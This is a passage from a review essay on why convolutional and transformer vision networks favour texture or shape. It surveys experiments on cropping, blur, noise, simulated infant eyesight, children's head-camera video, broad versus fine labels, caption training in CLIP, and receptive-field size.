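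The brain must represent the arrangement of an object's parts somewhere, since people can easily tell an object from its scrambled version. It may do so in other regions, or in patterns of activity that the measurements did not capture. Until researchers know where, a network's match with the visual cortex is weak evidence that the network recognises whole shapes, and tests that rearrange the parts are more informative.

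## How much depends on the training images?

Training ResNet-50 on photographs in the style of paintings raised its shape-bias score from 22% to 81%, so training images can make a large difference. But children come to favour shape without seeing such images. If the data explanation applies beyond this dataset, less artificial changes to the images should also move networks towards shape, and something in ordinary ImageNet training should explain why networks favour texture.

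### Large letters made of small ones

CNNs might favour texture because shape is harder for them to learn. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this with AlexNet and ResNet-50 in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They trained the networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, labelled by shape in one task and by texture in the other, and compared how well the networks learned each task.

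This comparison is hard to make fairly with images like the cat with elephant skin, because style transfer may preserve one cue better than the other. The researchers therefore also used a kind of image that the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s, in which small copies of one letter form a different, larger letter. A large H made of small Ts counts as H in the shape task and T in the texture task. Both tasks use the same 26 letters, and a perfect learner would do equally well on both. The 3,250 images covered every pair of different letters in five positions, with each image tilted by up to 45 degrees. In the shape task, the test images used small letters that the network had not seen in training.

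Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less time to learn the large ones. A network limited to 17-pixel patches did better on the small letters, which suggests that recognizing the large ones requires information from a wider area.

The small letters are shapes too, so the experiment compares large shapes with small ones rather than outlines with textures such as fur. In each task only one cue predicted the label, whereas in most photographs both do. When Kayyam trained networks on striped squares and dotted circles, where both cues predicted the label, the networks classified by texture. The two results are compatible because CNNs can learn large shapes when the labels require it but may still rely on texture when either cue would work.

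### What cropping hides

Random cropping, a routine step in training, may be one cause of the texture preference. The training program usually cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and resizes it to a standard square. Nearly half of these crops show less than half of the photograph. One crop of a beagle might contain only its flank and another its head and front legs. Most of the crops contain fur, but few contain the whole outline, so fur becomes the more dependable cue.

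To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained four CNNs with random crops and again with crops from the centre of each photograph.

| Network | Shape-bias score, random crops | Shape-bias score, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
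| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Training on centre crops raised the shape-bias score of all four networks. ResNet-50 gave shape answers for 16.3% of the test images, up from 11.7%, so the increase did not come only from poorer recognition of texture. Accuracy fell by 3 to 9 percentage points, probably because each network was trained on one view of each photograph instead of many. All four networks still favoured texture, so cropping explains only part of the texture bias.

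### Recolouring, blur and noise

The researchers also noted that most photographs in standard datasets show well-lit scenes, while people see objects in much more varied light. They applied each of several alterations to a random half of the training images. Noise had the largest effect on its own, raising ResNet-50's shape-bias score from 19.5% to 30.7%. Recolouring raised it to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Turning images by multiples of 90 degrees made no difference, and covering a random square made little difference. Both results are expected under the data explanation, because neither change makes an object's surface a less reliable cue.

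The effects added up when the researchers combined the alterations. Each row in this table includes all the changes above it.

| Change to training | Shape-bias score | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Recolouring | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
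| Crops covering at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations to 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The first three changes raised the score by 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The last three raised the score by another 26.1 points but lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. The network also improved at recognising hand-drawn sketches, from 22.4% to 30.5%, although the best result, 30.9%, came before the last two changes.

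Shape answers more than tripled, and the network still gave one of the two conflicting categories for about 60% of images, as before, so the rise did not come only from poorer recognition of texture. However, the network may have used small pieces of contour, because noise and blur can leave an ear or a wheel recognisable.

Other changes mattered less. ResNet-50 scored 37.0% after one form of self-supervised learning, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training with labels. But it scored 40.4% when trained with both labels and the alterations from the self-supervised method, so the alterations seem to explain the difference. Replacing convolution with attention among nearby positions lowered the score only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%.

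Hermann and colleagues also tested whether networks that classify images by texture still contain information about shape. They froze trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks, then trained a simple classifier on the outputs of a late layer to identify either the shape or the texture in images where the two conflicted. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The classifier identified 77.9% of shapes and 65.6% of textures from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures from ResNet-50's.

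Shape was harder to decode from the layers after these. In ResNet-50, the drop in decoding accuracy came at a step that averages each filter's responses over the whole image, which discards their positions. Augmentation may therefore work partly by making the final layers use shape information that a standard network already contains but mostly doesn't use.

### Does blur alone do it?

Much of what people see is blurred, because the eye has high resolution only near the centre of gaze. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight CNN designs with two amounts of blur. The weaker version used mostly clear images, to imitate how often objects are out of focus in daily life. It slightly increased the networks' shape bias in all sixteen test categories. In the stronger version, four-fifths of the images had some blur, and shape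 bias rose much more, though not to the human level.

Networks trained on strongly blurred images often relied on a distinctive part of an object, such as a bottle cap or a dog's head, according to maps of the image regions that most affected their answers. They may have switched from texture to large parts without using the whole outline.

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, tested more directly whether networks use an object's overall layout. They trained AlexNet on sixteen categories with half the images blurred, which slightly reduced its preference for texture. They then covered alternate tiles of the test images in grey, which removes local detail but keeps the overall layout. People lose little accuracy on such images, while standard CNNs lose much more, and training with blur did not help.

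Yoshihara and colleagues also trained a network on strongly blurred images first, then reduced the blur step by step, roughly as a child's eyesight improves. By the end, this network was only slightly better at recognising blurred images than one trained entirely on sharp images. The network trained on a constant mixture of blurred and sharp images tolerated blur about as well as people do.

### From a newborn's eyesight to an adult's

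In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) suspected that blur was the wrong part of infant vision to focus on. They collected measurements of how eyesight changes from birth to age 25 and used them to alter training images. Each pass through the images, called an epoch, represented one to four months of life. Three aspects of the simulated vision improved with age.

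The first was acuity, the ability to see fine detail. The researchers imitated poor acuity with blur of width σ, in pixels:

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x)

Here w is the image width and x is acuity written as a fraction, so 20/20 is 1. In an image 224 pixels wide, acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of about 9 pixels, and normal adult acuity gives about 0.3.

The second was contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint differences in brightness. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, each with its own strength. The program calculated these patterns, deleted those below a threshold and rebuilt the image from the rest. At an age of t months, the threshold was:

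T = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the strength of the image's strongest pattern, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. β determines how much a newborn misses, and λ is the age after which the threshold falls faster. With β at 0.0001, a simulated newborn misses every pattern less than one ten-thousandth as strong as the strongest. When C reaches 1, the threshold is zero and no patterns are missed.

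The third was colour vision, which the researchers imitated by mixing each photograph with a grey copy and gradually reducing the share of grey.

The researchers trained ResNet-50 on ecoset and tested it on ordinary sharp images. Without the simulated development, it had a shape-bias score of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A setting that favoured accuracy raised the score to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced setting raised the score to 0.83 but reduced accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. The setting that most favoured shape raised the score to 0.90, similar to that of young children. On the smaller dataset they used to choose these settings, stronger shape preferences generally came with lower accuracy.

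The researchers tried 48 combinations of settings on that smaller dataset, so the best results there may be partly luck. But the chosen settings also worked on ecoset and ImageNet without further adjustment, and the balanced one raised shape bias in eight other network designs. These scores can't be compared directly with those from earlier studies, because Lu and colleagues calculated a score for each category and took the median. They describe their networks' reliance on shape as the strongest reported, but Imagen had scored 99% in the study by Jaini and colleagues.

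The researchers trained both the standard and the developmental networks with some blur, greyscale and brightness changes, and avoided very small crops for both. These measures cover much of what Hermann and colleagues had recommended, so the increase from 0.34 is in addition to any effect of those measures.

### Contrast matters more than blur

To find out which aspect of development mattered most, the researchers trained networks with different combinations of the three.

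| What developed during training | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour vision | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast sensitivity accounted for most of the increase. Lu and colleagues explain that the strongest broad patterns in an image mainly show an object's overall shape, while weak ones show little beyond texture. Removing weak patterns therefore makes texture less informative but preserves much of the shape. Blur removes fine detail, whether strong or weak, but leaves faint, broad variations in the surface.

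The comparison somewhat disadvantages blur, however. The researchers could adjust the strength and duration of the contrast loss through β and λ, but they took the amount of blur at each age from measurements of eyesight. Acuity also matures sooner than contrast sensitivity, so the networks spent less of their training with strong blur. Jang and Tong used blur throughout training and saw a much larger effect. Each combination in the table comes from a single network, so the small difference between 0.41 and 0.44 is unreliable.

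Another experiment tested whether the order of development mattered. The researchers kept the same values for acuity, contrast and colour but shuffled them in time, so a network might have a newborn's eyesight in one epoch and a teenager's in another. After the first 20 simulated months, networks with the normal order had much higher shape-bias scores than those with the shuffled order, giving more shape answers and fewer texture answers. Three networks of each kind showed the same pattern.

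This result supports the second explanation for grouping by shape, that early training gives a network a lasting preference. If only the mixture of images mattered, their order should have made little difference. The result also suggests why Yoshihara and colleagues saw so little benefit from starting with blurred images. Blur may not push a network towards shape strongly enough for the effect to last.

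The developmental networks became strongly shape-biased by about 20 simulated months, and Lu and colleagues point out that children show the bias at around two years. The match is weak evidence because the researchers chose how many months each training epoch represented. Twenty months equalled ten epochs in the balanced setting and would equal five in the setting that favoured accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that the networks learned to combine distant parts of a shape. In pictures where the layout of a natural scene forms a hidden object, a developmental network named the object 36.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylised photographs.

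### Video from children's head cameras

The developmental networks imitated infant vision but were still trained on photographs from the internet. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) instead trained networks on video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. They found that general-purpose self-supervised learning produced useful visual representations from this video.

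*Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) extended this work with newer methods. The videos cover ages 6 to 31 months and total 472 hours, about 40 days of waking life. Orhan and Lake trained a separate network on each child's video, without labels, and tested it on nine tasks, including recognising objects and places. The networks averaged 65% to 70% of the performance of a similar network trained on ImageNet, compared with 19% for an untrained one. A network trained on a tenth of ImageNet did about as well as the networks trained on the videos.

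The researchers averaged the representations of ImageNet photographs in each of the 1,000 categories and plotted the averages to see which categories had formed. Dogs, birds, reptiles, insects, vehicles, musical instruments, food and clothing each tended to cluster together. Most of these are superordinate categories, although dog is basic-level. Networks trained on each of the three children's videos formed similar clusters, while an untrained network formed weak ones or none.

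Shared backgrounds might explain part of the clustering, because these networks were more sensitive to backgrounds than the one trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so learning to separate objects from backgrounds may require seeing the objects in many places. The nearest matches for a photograph of an elephant included dogs, primates and other mammals, but some groupings also followed appearance. The matches for a thatched roof, for example, included rolls of hay with a similar texture.

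It is less clear whether such video produces a shape bias. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* tested a CNN that Orhan, Gupta and Lake had trained on one child's video. In that study's version of the dax task, the CNN favoured texture on the original cue-conflict images, but chose the shape match about 70% to 80% of the time when the background was white.

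That looks close to a toddler's result, but the test used familiar objects such as cats and bottles, and each shape match lined up exactly with the original. Even an untrained ResNet-50 favoured shape in this test. When the researchers used unfamiliar shapes and placed them at random, networks generally chose the shape match less often, and the untrained ResNet-50 chose it at about chance level. Networks trained on ImageNet labels or on captioned images still favoured shape more than untrained networks of the same design. The researchers made no such comparison for the network trained on the child's video.

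The training method could also produce a preference for shape. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without labels chose the shape match almost every time on white backgrounds. Its training included blur and recolouring, which raise shape bias in other networks. Orhan and Lake's best-performing method used the same kinds of alteration, so a shape preference in a network like theirs could come from the alterations and not from what the child saw.

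The children's videos may also lack the variation that teaches a learner to favour shape. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) studies infants' views of eight common object categories at mealtimes and emphasises how often they see the same individual objects. Many views of one blue cup can teach an infant what that cup looks like from different angles, but not that cups vary more in colour than in shape, because that cup's shape and colour both stay the same. In the model by Kemp and colleagues, learning this requires at least two members of the same category.

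### Larger collections of children's video

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) used more video than earlier work, with 868 hours from 34 children. It trained a ViT to predict a frame from a tenth of that frame's patches and a full frame from less than half a second earlier. To do this, the model has to learn which parts of the scene move together.

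The researchers could find an object without any category labels by shifting one small patch of it and checking which other pixels the network predicted would move too. This method was about as accurate as several programs trained on labelled outlines. A network trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks.

This shows that what a child sees contains enough information to learn where objects begin and end. A learner needs these boundaries to compare outlines, but it could find the edge of a cup and still group cups by colour. Aw and colleagues also report that standard self-supervised methods learn much less from children's video than from ImageNet, so what a network can learn from the same images also depends on how it learns.

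Adding speech would allow a better test of Smith and colleagues' proposal that names produce the shape bias. Researchers could train one network on a child's video with speech and another on the same video without it, then give both the dax task with unfamiliar objects. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much training data from the original three children. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) provides two types of vision-language model trained on the larger collection. Such models can learn to connect words with objects, although *EgoBabyVLM* notes that the robustness and generality of this learning are still uncertain.

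### Is augmentation data or a built-in preference?

Much of the evidence in favour of the data explanation comes from augmentation, so it matters whether augmentation should count as data. In the usual form of training with augmentation, the program minimises:

average over photographs of E[loss(f(a(x)), y)]

Here x is a photograph, y is its label, a is a random alteration, f is the network, and E is the average over alterations. The label stays the same under every alteration. If the program recolours a photograph of a beagle in twenty ways and labels every copy "beagle", the network learns to rely less on colour.

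Augmentation should count as part of the data rather than the architecture, because it changes the training images and not the network's design. Depending on the augmentation, the same ResNet-50 can favour either texture or shape. Networks trained on unaltered satellite images rely heavily on texture, which also suggests that the training images influence which cue a network favours.

But augmentation adds assumptions that the original photographs don't contain. Researchers who recolour images without changing the labels assume that colour doesn't affect the category, and this gives the network an inductive bias against rules that rely on colour. Random cropping adds a bias towards texture, because a crop that shows only a patch of a dog's flank is still labelled "dog". The texture bias of standard networks therefore comes partly from researchers' choice of augmentation, not only from ImageNet's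 photographs.

Infants' limited eyesight also makes it harder to separate what is built in from what is learned. The limits are built in because they come from the body, but they affect learning by changing the images that reach the brain.

People may also depend less on their data than networks do. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people new categories in which features other than shape sometimes predicted the answer better. The participants still concentrated on shape and overlooked many of the more useful features. Because they already had years of visual experience, the experiment can't establish whether this preference was innate or learned early. A network whose shape bias comes from its training images could match people on the cue-conflict test and still respond differently from them when another feature is more useful in a new task.

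## How much depends on the labels and the training goal?

A network that has to tell dog breeds apart may benefit from attending to coat and colour, while one that only has to tell dogs from chairs could rely on outlines. If so, ImageNet's many dog breeds may help explain why networks trained on it favour texture, and training on the same photographs with broader labels should push networks towards shape.

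### Dog breeds and fur

Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, tested part of this idea by making networks rely less on texture and seeing which mistakes they then made. They trained CNNs without labels on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, by matching altered copies of each photograph and separating different photographs. The researchers added a patchwork of small squares cut from random places in the same photograph, and trained the network to separate that from the photograph too. A patchwork made from a beagle has plenty of fur but no recognisable dog. The loss for one photograph is:

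loss = −log [ e^(z·z₊/τ) / ( e^(z·z₊/τ) + e^(α·z·z₋/τ) + Σₙ e^(z·zₙ/τ) ) ]

Here z and z₊ are the representations of the two copies, z₋ of the patchwork, and each zₙ of another photograph. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss responds to small differences in similarity, and α sets the penalty for resembling the patchwork.

The shape-bias score rose steadily with α. When α was 3, a classifier using the network's representations named the right breed for 67.6% of dog photographs, down from 72.9% without the patchworks. It still recognised 97.7% of them as some kind of dog, down from 97.8%. Accuracy over all 100 categories fell by 2.3 percentage points, so it fell more for the breeds than for most categories.

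Fine surface detail therefore seems to matter more for naming a dog's breed than for recognising that it is a dog. But some of the squares were up to 72 pixels wide, enough to hold an ear or an eye, so the penalty probably discouraged the use of local shape too. The networks also learned their representations without labels, so the experiment can't show that breed labels cause a preference for texture.

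Removing the breeds is evidently not enough to reverse the preference for texture. Lu and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has basic-level labels, and its shape-bias score was only 0.34.

### Broad labels first, narrower ones later

A more direct test keeps the photographs the same, changes the labels and measures shape bias. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, did this with 30 basic-level categories from ImageNet in ten superordinate groups of three, such as lion, gazelle and orangutan under mammal. They trained small CNNs with the same architecture on the basic-level labels, on the superordinate labels, or on one set followed by the other.

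To measure shape bias, the researchers used style transfer to give objects the texture of another category. They took a network's answer to be the category whose average representation was closest to the test image's representation. The table also shows how well a simple classifier could identify the 30 categories from each network's representations, and how closely the similarities between categories in each network matched those in brain scans of three people.

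| Labels used in training | Shape-bias score | Basic-level accuracy | Correlation with brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | No preference for shape | 87% | 0.50 |
| Superordinate only | No preference for shape | 80% | 0.42 |
| Basic, then superordinate | 0.55 | 85% | 0.50 |
| Superordinate, then basic | 0.59 | 86% | 0.54 |

Broad labels alone did not make the network favour shape. By the researchers' test statistics, the two networks trained on a single level trailed the best one by almost the same margin. This fits Rosch's outlines, since members of a superordinate category such as mammal or vehicle don't share a distinctive shape. If labels can make networks favour shape, basic-level labels should have the strongest effect, and broader ones may not help.

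The reason using both levels helped is less clear. Ahn and colleagues also trained a network on meaningless groups, such as one containing flute, lemon and lion, before the basic-level labels. Sometimes it did about as well as the network that started with real superordinate groups, both at recognising altered images and at matching the brain scans. The benefit may come from starting with any coarse task, or from a second round of training. Wang and Cottrell had found that extra training explained about half of the apparent benefit of starting with basic-level labels.

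The networks were also small, with about 1 million weights compared with roughly 23 million in ResNet-50, and none had to tell dog breeds apart. A better test of the breed hypothesis would measure shape bias in networks like Peterson's, which learned from the full ImageNet set with either the usual labels or basic-level ones.

### Eight classes instead of 1,000

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on ImageNet divided into as few as two classes and tested how closely the networks matched people.

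To make the classes, they ran about 1.26 million ImageNet photographs through a trained network such as CLIP and found the principal components of its representations. The first principal component is the direction along which the representations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation. Every photograph i gets a score on each component j:

score(i, j) = (xᵢ − μ) · vⱼ

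Here xᵢ is the photograph's representation, scaled to a length of 1, μ is the average of all the representations, and vⱼ is the component. The median score divides the photographs in half. Splitting on the first component gives two classes, adding the second gives four, and n components give 2ⁿ. With three components, a photograph's class is its pattern of high and low scores, such as high, low, high. CLIP's first component separated natural objects from manufactured ones, and its second separated big cats from fruit on branches. Each of the eight CLIP classes contained between 94,073 and 221,129 photographs.

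The researchers then trained networks from scratch on 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 of these classes, or on the original 1,000 categories. Most were CNNs similar to AlexNet. The photographs, augmentation and training schedule stayed the same, and only the labels and the size of the final layer changed. Each version was trained three times, with different starting weights.

Mehta and Bonner used similarity analysis to compare the networks with brain scans of eight people viewing natural scenes, electrode recordings from two macaques viewing objects, and human odd-one-out choices for the THINGS objects. For each network, they chose the best-matching layer on one set of images and measured its agreement on another.

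Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network in agreement with the higher visual areas of both species. They clearly exceeded it in agreement with people's similarity judgments. The network trained on eight CLIP classes also scored higher than every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, although the researchers did not test those differences statistically. Networks trained on broad classes with only 10,000 photographs agreed with the judgments better than the 1,000-class network trained on about a million. The main results also held for ResNet-50, a newer CNN called ConvNeXt and a ViT.

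An excess of dog breeds is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 1,000 categories came from the 2010 ImageNet list, before the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds.

The method of comparison may explain part of the gap, because similarity analysis can give a high score to a network that separates only broad groups. Even training on two CLIP classes produced a closer match to the similarity judgments than training on 1,000 categories. Mehta and Bonner checked the objects one at a time and found better agreement for 82% of them with eight classes than with 1,000. But this check has the same weakness, because each object's score depends on its similarity to all the others, most of which belong to different broad groups. The unsupervised matching that Takahashi and colleagues used would be a better test of whether the eight-class network also captures finer distinctions.

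Giving the networks' features new weights to predict the brain scans removed most of the broadly trained networks' advantage. By this measure, networks trained on eight broad classes came close to the 1,000-class network, and those trained on 32 matched it. The 1,000-class network therefore seems to contain much of the same information about the visual cortex but to weight it differently. Extra detail alone doesn't explain the difference, because the broadly trained network still agreed better with people and with the brain scans when the researchers reduced both networks' representations to their leading components.

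### Where the broad classes came from

A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits of information, and one with 1,000 possible values carries at most about ten. But the choice of classes may reflect much more knowledge than that. CLIP had already learned from captioned images, so its division between natural and manufactured things could pass on some of what it learned from language.

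Mehta and Bonner first tested whether any coarse division would work. They shrank each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and split the photographs into classes along the principal components of the raw pixel values, which mostly reflect properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these classes matched the higher visual areas less well than untrained networks did, so the benefit depends on which photographs the classes group together.

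They then tried three other sources of labels. The first was DINOv3, which learned without labels or captions. The second was a set of three distinctions they chose themselves: natural or manufactured, small enough to hold in a hand or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model classified each ImageNet category on each distinction, and the researchers checked and corrected the results. The third was WordNet, which they cut off at different depths to get between 2 and 57 classes. The table compares each set of labels with the 1,000 categories.

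| Source of the broad classes | Agreement with human visual cortex | Agreement with similarity judgments |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Matched or exceeded | Higher, even with two classes |
| DINOv3 | Reached the same level | Higher with eight or more classes |
| Three chosen distinctions | About equal | Higher |
| WordNet | Higher only with 57 classes | Higher with ten or more classes |

These results show that the benefit doesn't depend on copying CLIP. Neither the chosen distinctions nor WordNet requires a pretrained network, though the chosen distinctions did slightly worse than CLIP's eight classes. But both come from people's knowledge of objects, and DINOv3 had already learned from many photographs. The experiments show that a few broad classes are enough to train a network that agrees well with people, but not that a network or an infant could find suitable classes from scratch.

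The results also don't show that broad classes make networks favour shape. Mehta and Bonner did not report a shape-bias score, and a network can match people's similarity judgements without using shape much. For instance, it could separate mammals from vehicles by fur. Colour would help too, because AlexNet's first component separated colourful natural scenes from manufactured objects with little colour.

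### Basic-level labels and ecoset

Mehrer and colleagues built the ecoset dataset to test labels closer to the ones people use. They chose its categories from nouns that are common in film and television subtitles and that people rate as concrete. Unlike the ImageNet list, ecoset's list includes man, woman and child. The team trained ten copies each of two CNN designs on ecoset and on ImageNet, then compared the networks with two sets of brain scans and with people's arrangements of 92 objects by similarity.

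Training on ecoset improved agreement with all three. For the similarity arrangements, the final layers captured about 6 to 7 percentage points more of the explainable variation. The improvement, which the researchers describe as modest, remained after they trimmed both datasets to the same number of categories and images. For the brain scans, the gains were larger for people and animals than for inanimate objects, although animate things make up only 19% of ecoset, compared with 39% of ImageNet.

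Other comparisons did not find the same advantage. *Human alignment of neural network representations* reports that ecoset networks matched people's similarity judgments less closely than ImageNet networks of the same design did. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (2024) found that ecoset and ImageNet versions of AlexNet had very similar representations of objects that resemble animals. The advantage may therefore depend on which objects are tested.

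Only 12.7% of ecoset's images also appear in ImageNet, so switching datasets changes the photographs as well as the labels. Peterson's experiment is better evidence about labels because it kept the photographs the same. Basic-level labels still improved the models' agreement with people's similarity ratings.

### Labels, matching and captions

The training goal can matter even when the labels don't change. *Human alignment of neural network representations* compared versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different loss functions and found that they differed substantially in how often they matched people's odd-one-out choices. Across all the models in the study, classification accuracy correlated only weakly with this agreement (0.10).

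Methods that train without labels also differ in how well the resulting networks match people's similarity judgments. Networks that learned both to match copies of the same photograph and to separate different photographs agreed with people better than networks that only matched copies, although the networks that only matched copies were better at classifying ImageNet. Networks trained to solve jigsaw puzzles or detect how far an image had been rotated agreed with people much less than either. For shape bias, Hermann and colleagues found that augmentation mattered more than whether ResNet-50 learned with labels, and Lu and colleagues extended their results on simulated infant vision to networks trained without labels.

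The effect of captions is harder to assess because models trained on them usually see far more images. *Language modulates vision* (2025) reports that agreement with people was higher for a network trained on labels than for one trained on images alone, and higher still for CLIP, which was trained on captions. But this comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of the training images.

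Some evidence suggests that much of CLIP's advantage comes from its data. *Human alignment of neural network representations* tested a very large ViT trained on about 3 billion labelled images without captions. After the researchers fitted a linear transformation to people's choices, this ViT and the caption-trained models all matched 60% to 61.5% of choices, against an estimated ceiling of 67%. The caption-trained models were trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images, and more data did not noticeably improve their results. A large and varied dataset can apparently make up for the lack of captions, at least on this test.

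However, large datasets don't seem to fully replace labels or captions. Takahashi and colleagues compared ResNets trained on the same ImageNet photographs with and without labels. The two kinds of network agreed with people about equally well in ordinary similarity analysis. But when the researchers matched individual objects without using their names, some of the label-trained networks got about 10% right, while the label-free networks failed. Adding labels after label-free training also raised the figure to about 10% in some networks. The best label-free network matched only 1.46% despite training on about a billion images, whereas one of the most successful CLIP models trained on just 12 million captioned images.

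This method is somewhat unstable. It produces many possible matchings, and many of the networks trained with labels or captions did no better than chance in the matching that best fitted the distances. They scored around 10% only when Takahashi and colleagues picked the matching with the most correct pairs. The networks trained without labels scored low even then.

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) made a more controlled comparison. In one task, 91 people saw 120 photographs and had to learn which of two dinosaurs would like each object as a gift. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In a second task, people picked the more valuable of two objects. The researchers used the representations of 86 networks to learn the same tasks and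 then predict people's choices. CLIP models took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second, but networks trained on more images also tended to do better.

To separate the two effects, Demircan and colleagues compared networks trained on the same 15 million or so captioned images. One group learned to match images with captions, another learned to match altered copies of the same image, and a third learned both. At every network size, the networks trained with captions predicted people's choices better than those trained only on images, and the networks trained on both tasks predicted them best. Captions therefore helped even when the images were the same, probably because they add information that the images don't provide.

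*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) compared caption training with image-only training on the same images. It also used the same augmentation for both, since recolouring and blur are usually applied only in image-only training. Neither method was always better for learning new tasks. The value of captions depended on the size of the dataset and on how well the captions described the images.

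### Do captions make networks favour shape?

Models trained on captions tend to score higher on shape bias than networks trained on ImageNet labels. Tu, Deng and Gedeon found this pattern when they compared 84 CLIP models with 127 other networks in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024). Doshi and colleagues also found the highest configural shape scores among models trained with captions. In both studies, the caption-trained models had also learned from different images than the models they were compared with.

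A better comparison comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models lost some of their shape bias after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels. The bias remained when the fine-tuning used the same photographs but kept CLIP's original goal of matching images with text. So the loss can't be due to the photographs alone, and training on labels must have contributed. But keeping the original goal may have preserved the bias only because it changed the model less, so the result doesn't show that captions created the bias.

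Model size doesn't explain the preference either. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), the larger of two CLIP models trained on the same 80 million captioned images scored 0.54 and the smaller scored 0.63.

Some CLIP models favour texture over shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* reports a shape bias of 20.8% for a CLIP model built on ResNet-50, slightly below the 22.2% of an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. Training with captions can therefore leave a network's preference for texture almost unchanged.

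## Does architecture decide the grouping, or do different designs converge?

CLIP models built on ViTs have much higher shape-bias scores than those built on CNNs, although both learn from captions. The network's design may therefore matter too, and CNNs might favour texture because of how they combine evidence.

### Averaging over positions

A standard ResNet ends by averaging each filter's responses over the whole image and passing the averages to a linear classifier. Leaving out a constant, the score for category c is:

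score(c) = w_c · [(1/N) Σₚ f(p)] = (1/N) Σₚ [w_c · f(p)]

Here f(p) is the list of filter responses at position p, N is the number of positions, and w_c holds the classifier's weights for category c. The two forms are equal, so scoring each position separately and averaging the scores gives the same result. Swapping the responses at two positions doesn't change that result. The arrangement of an object's parts can therefore affect the score only if f(p) reflects it. Whether f(p) does depends on how much of the image influences the filters at one position.

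In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNets by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, so that each feature depended on only a very small region of the image. They point out that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would. VGG-16, an ordinary CNN, behaved somewhat similarly, as its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on images that kept the local patterns but scrambled the layout. Deeper CNNs combined distant parts of an image more than VGG-16 did.

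Stacking layers widens the region of an image that can affect a filter's output. However, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that pixels near the centre of that region have most of the influence, which falls off towards the edges like a bell curve. According to *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022), the width of the influential region grows in proportion to K√L, where K is the filter width and L the number of layers. Doubling that width therefore takes filters twice as wide or four times as many layers.

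A ViT does not have this limit, since every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer. But how far across the image a layer can draw information may matter more than whether it uses attention. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* reports that a CNN with filters up to 31 positions wide had a higher shape bias than Swin, a ViT that applies attention within local windows. A version with 3-by-3 filters scored about the same as an ordinary ResNet. The comparison may not be fully controlled, because the main large-filter network trained for 300 passes through ImageNet, while the paper's experiments on filter size used 120.

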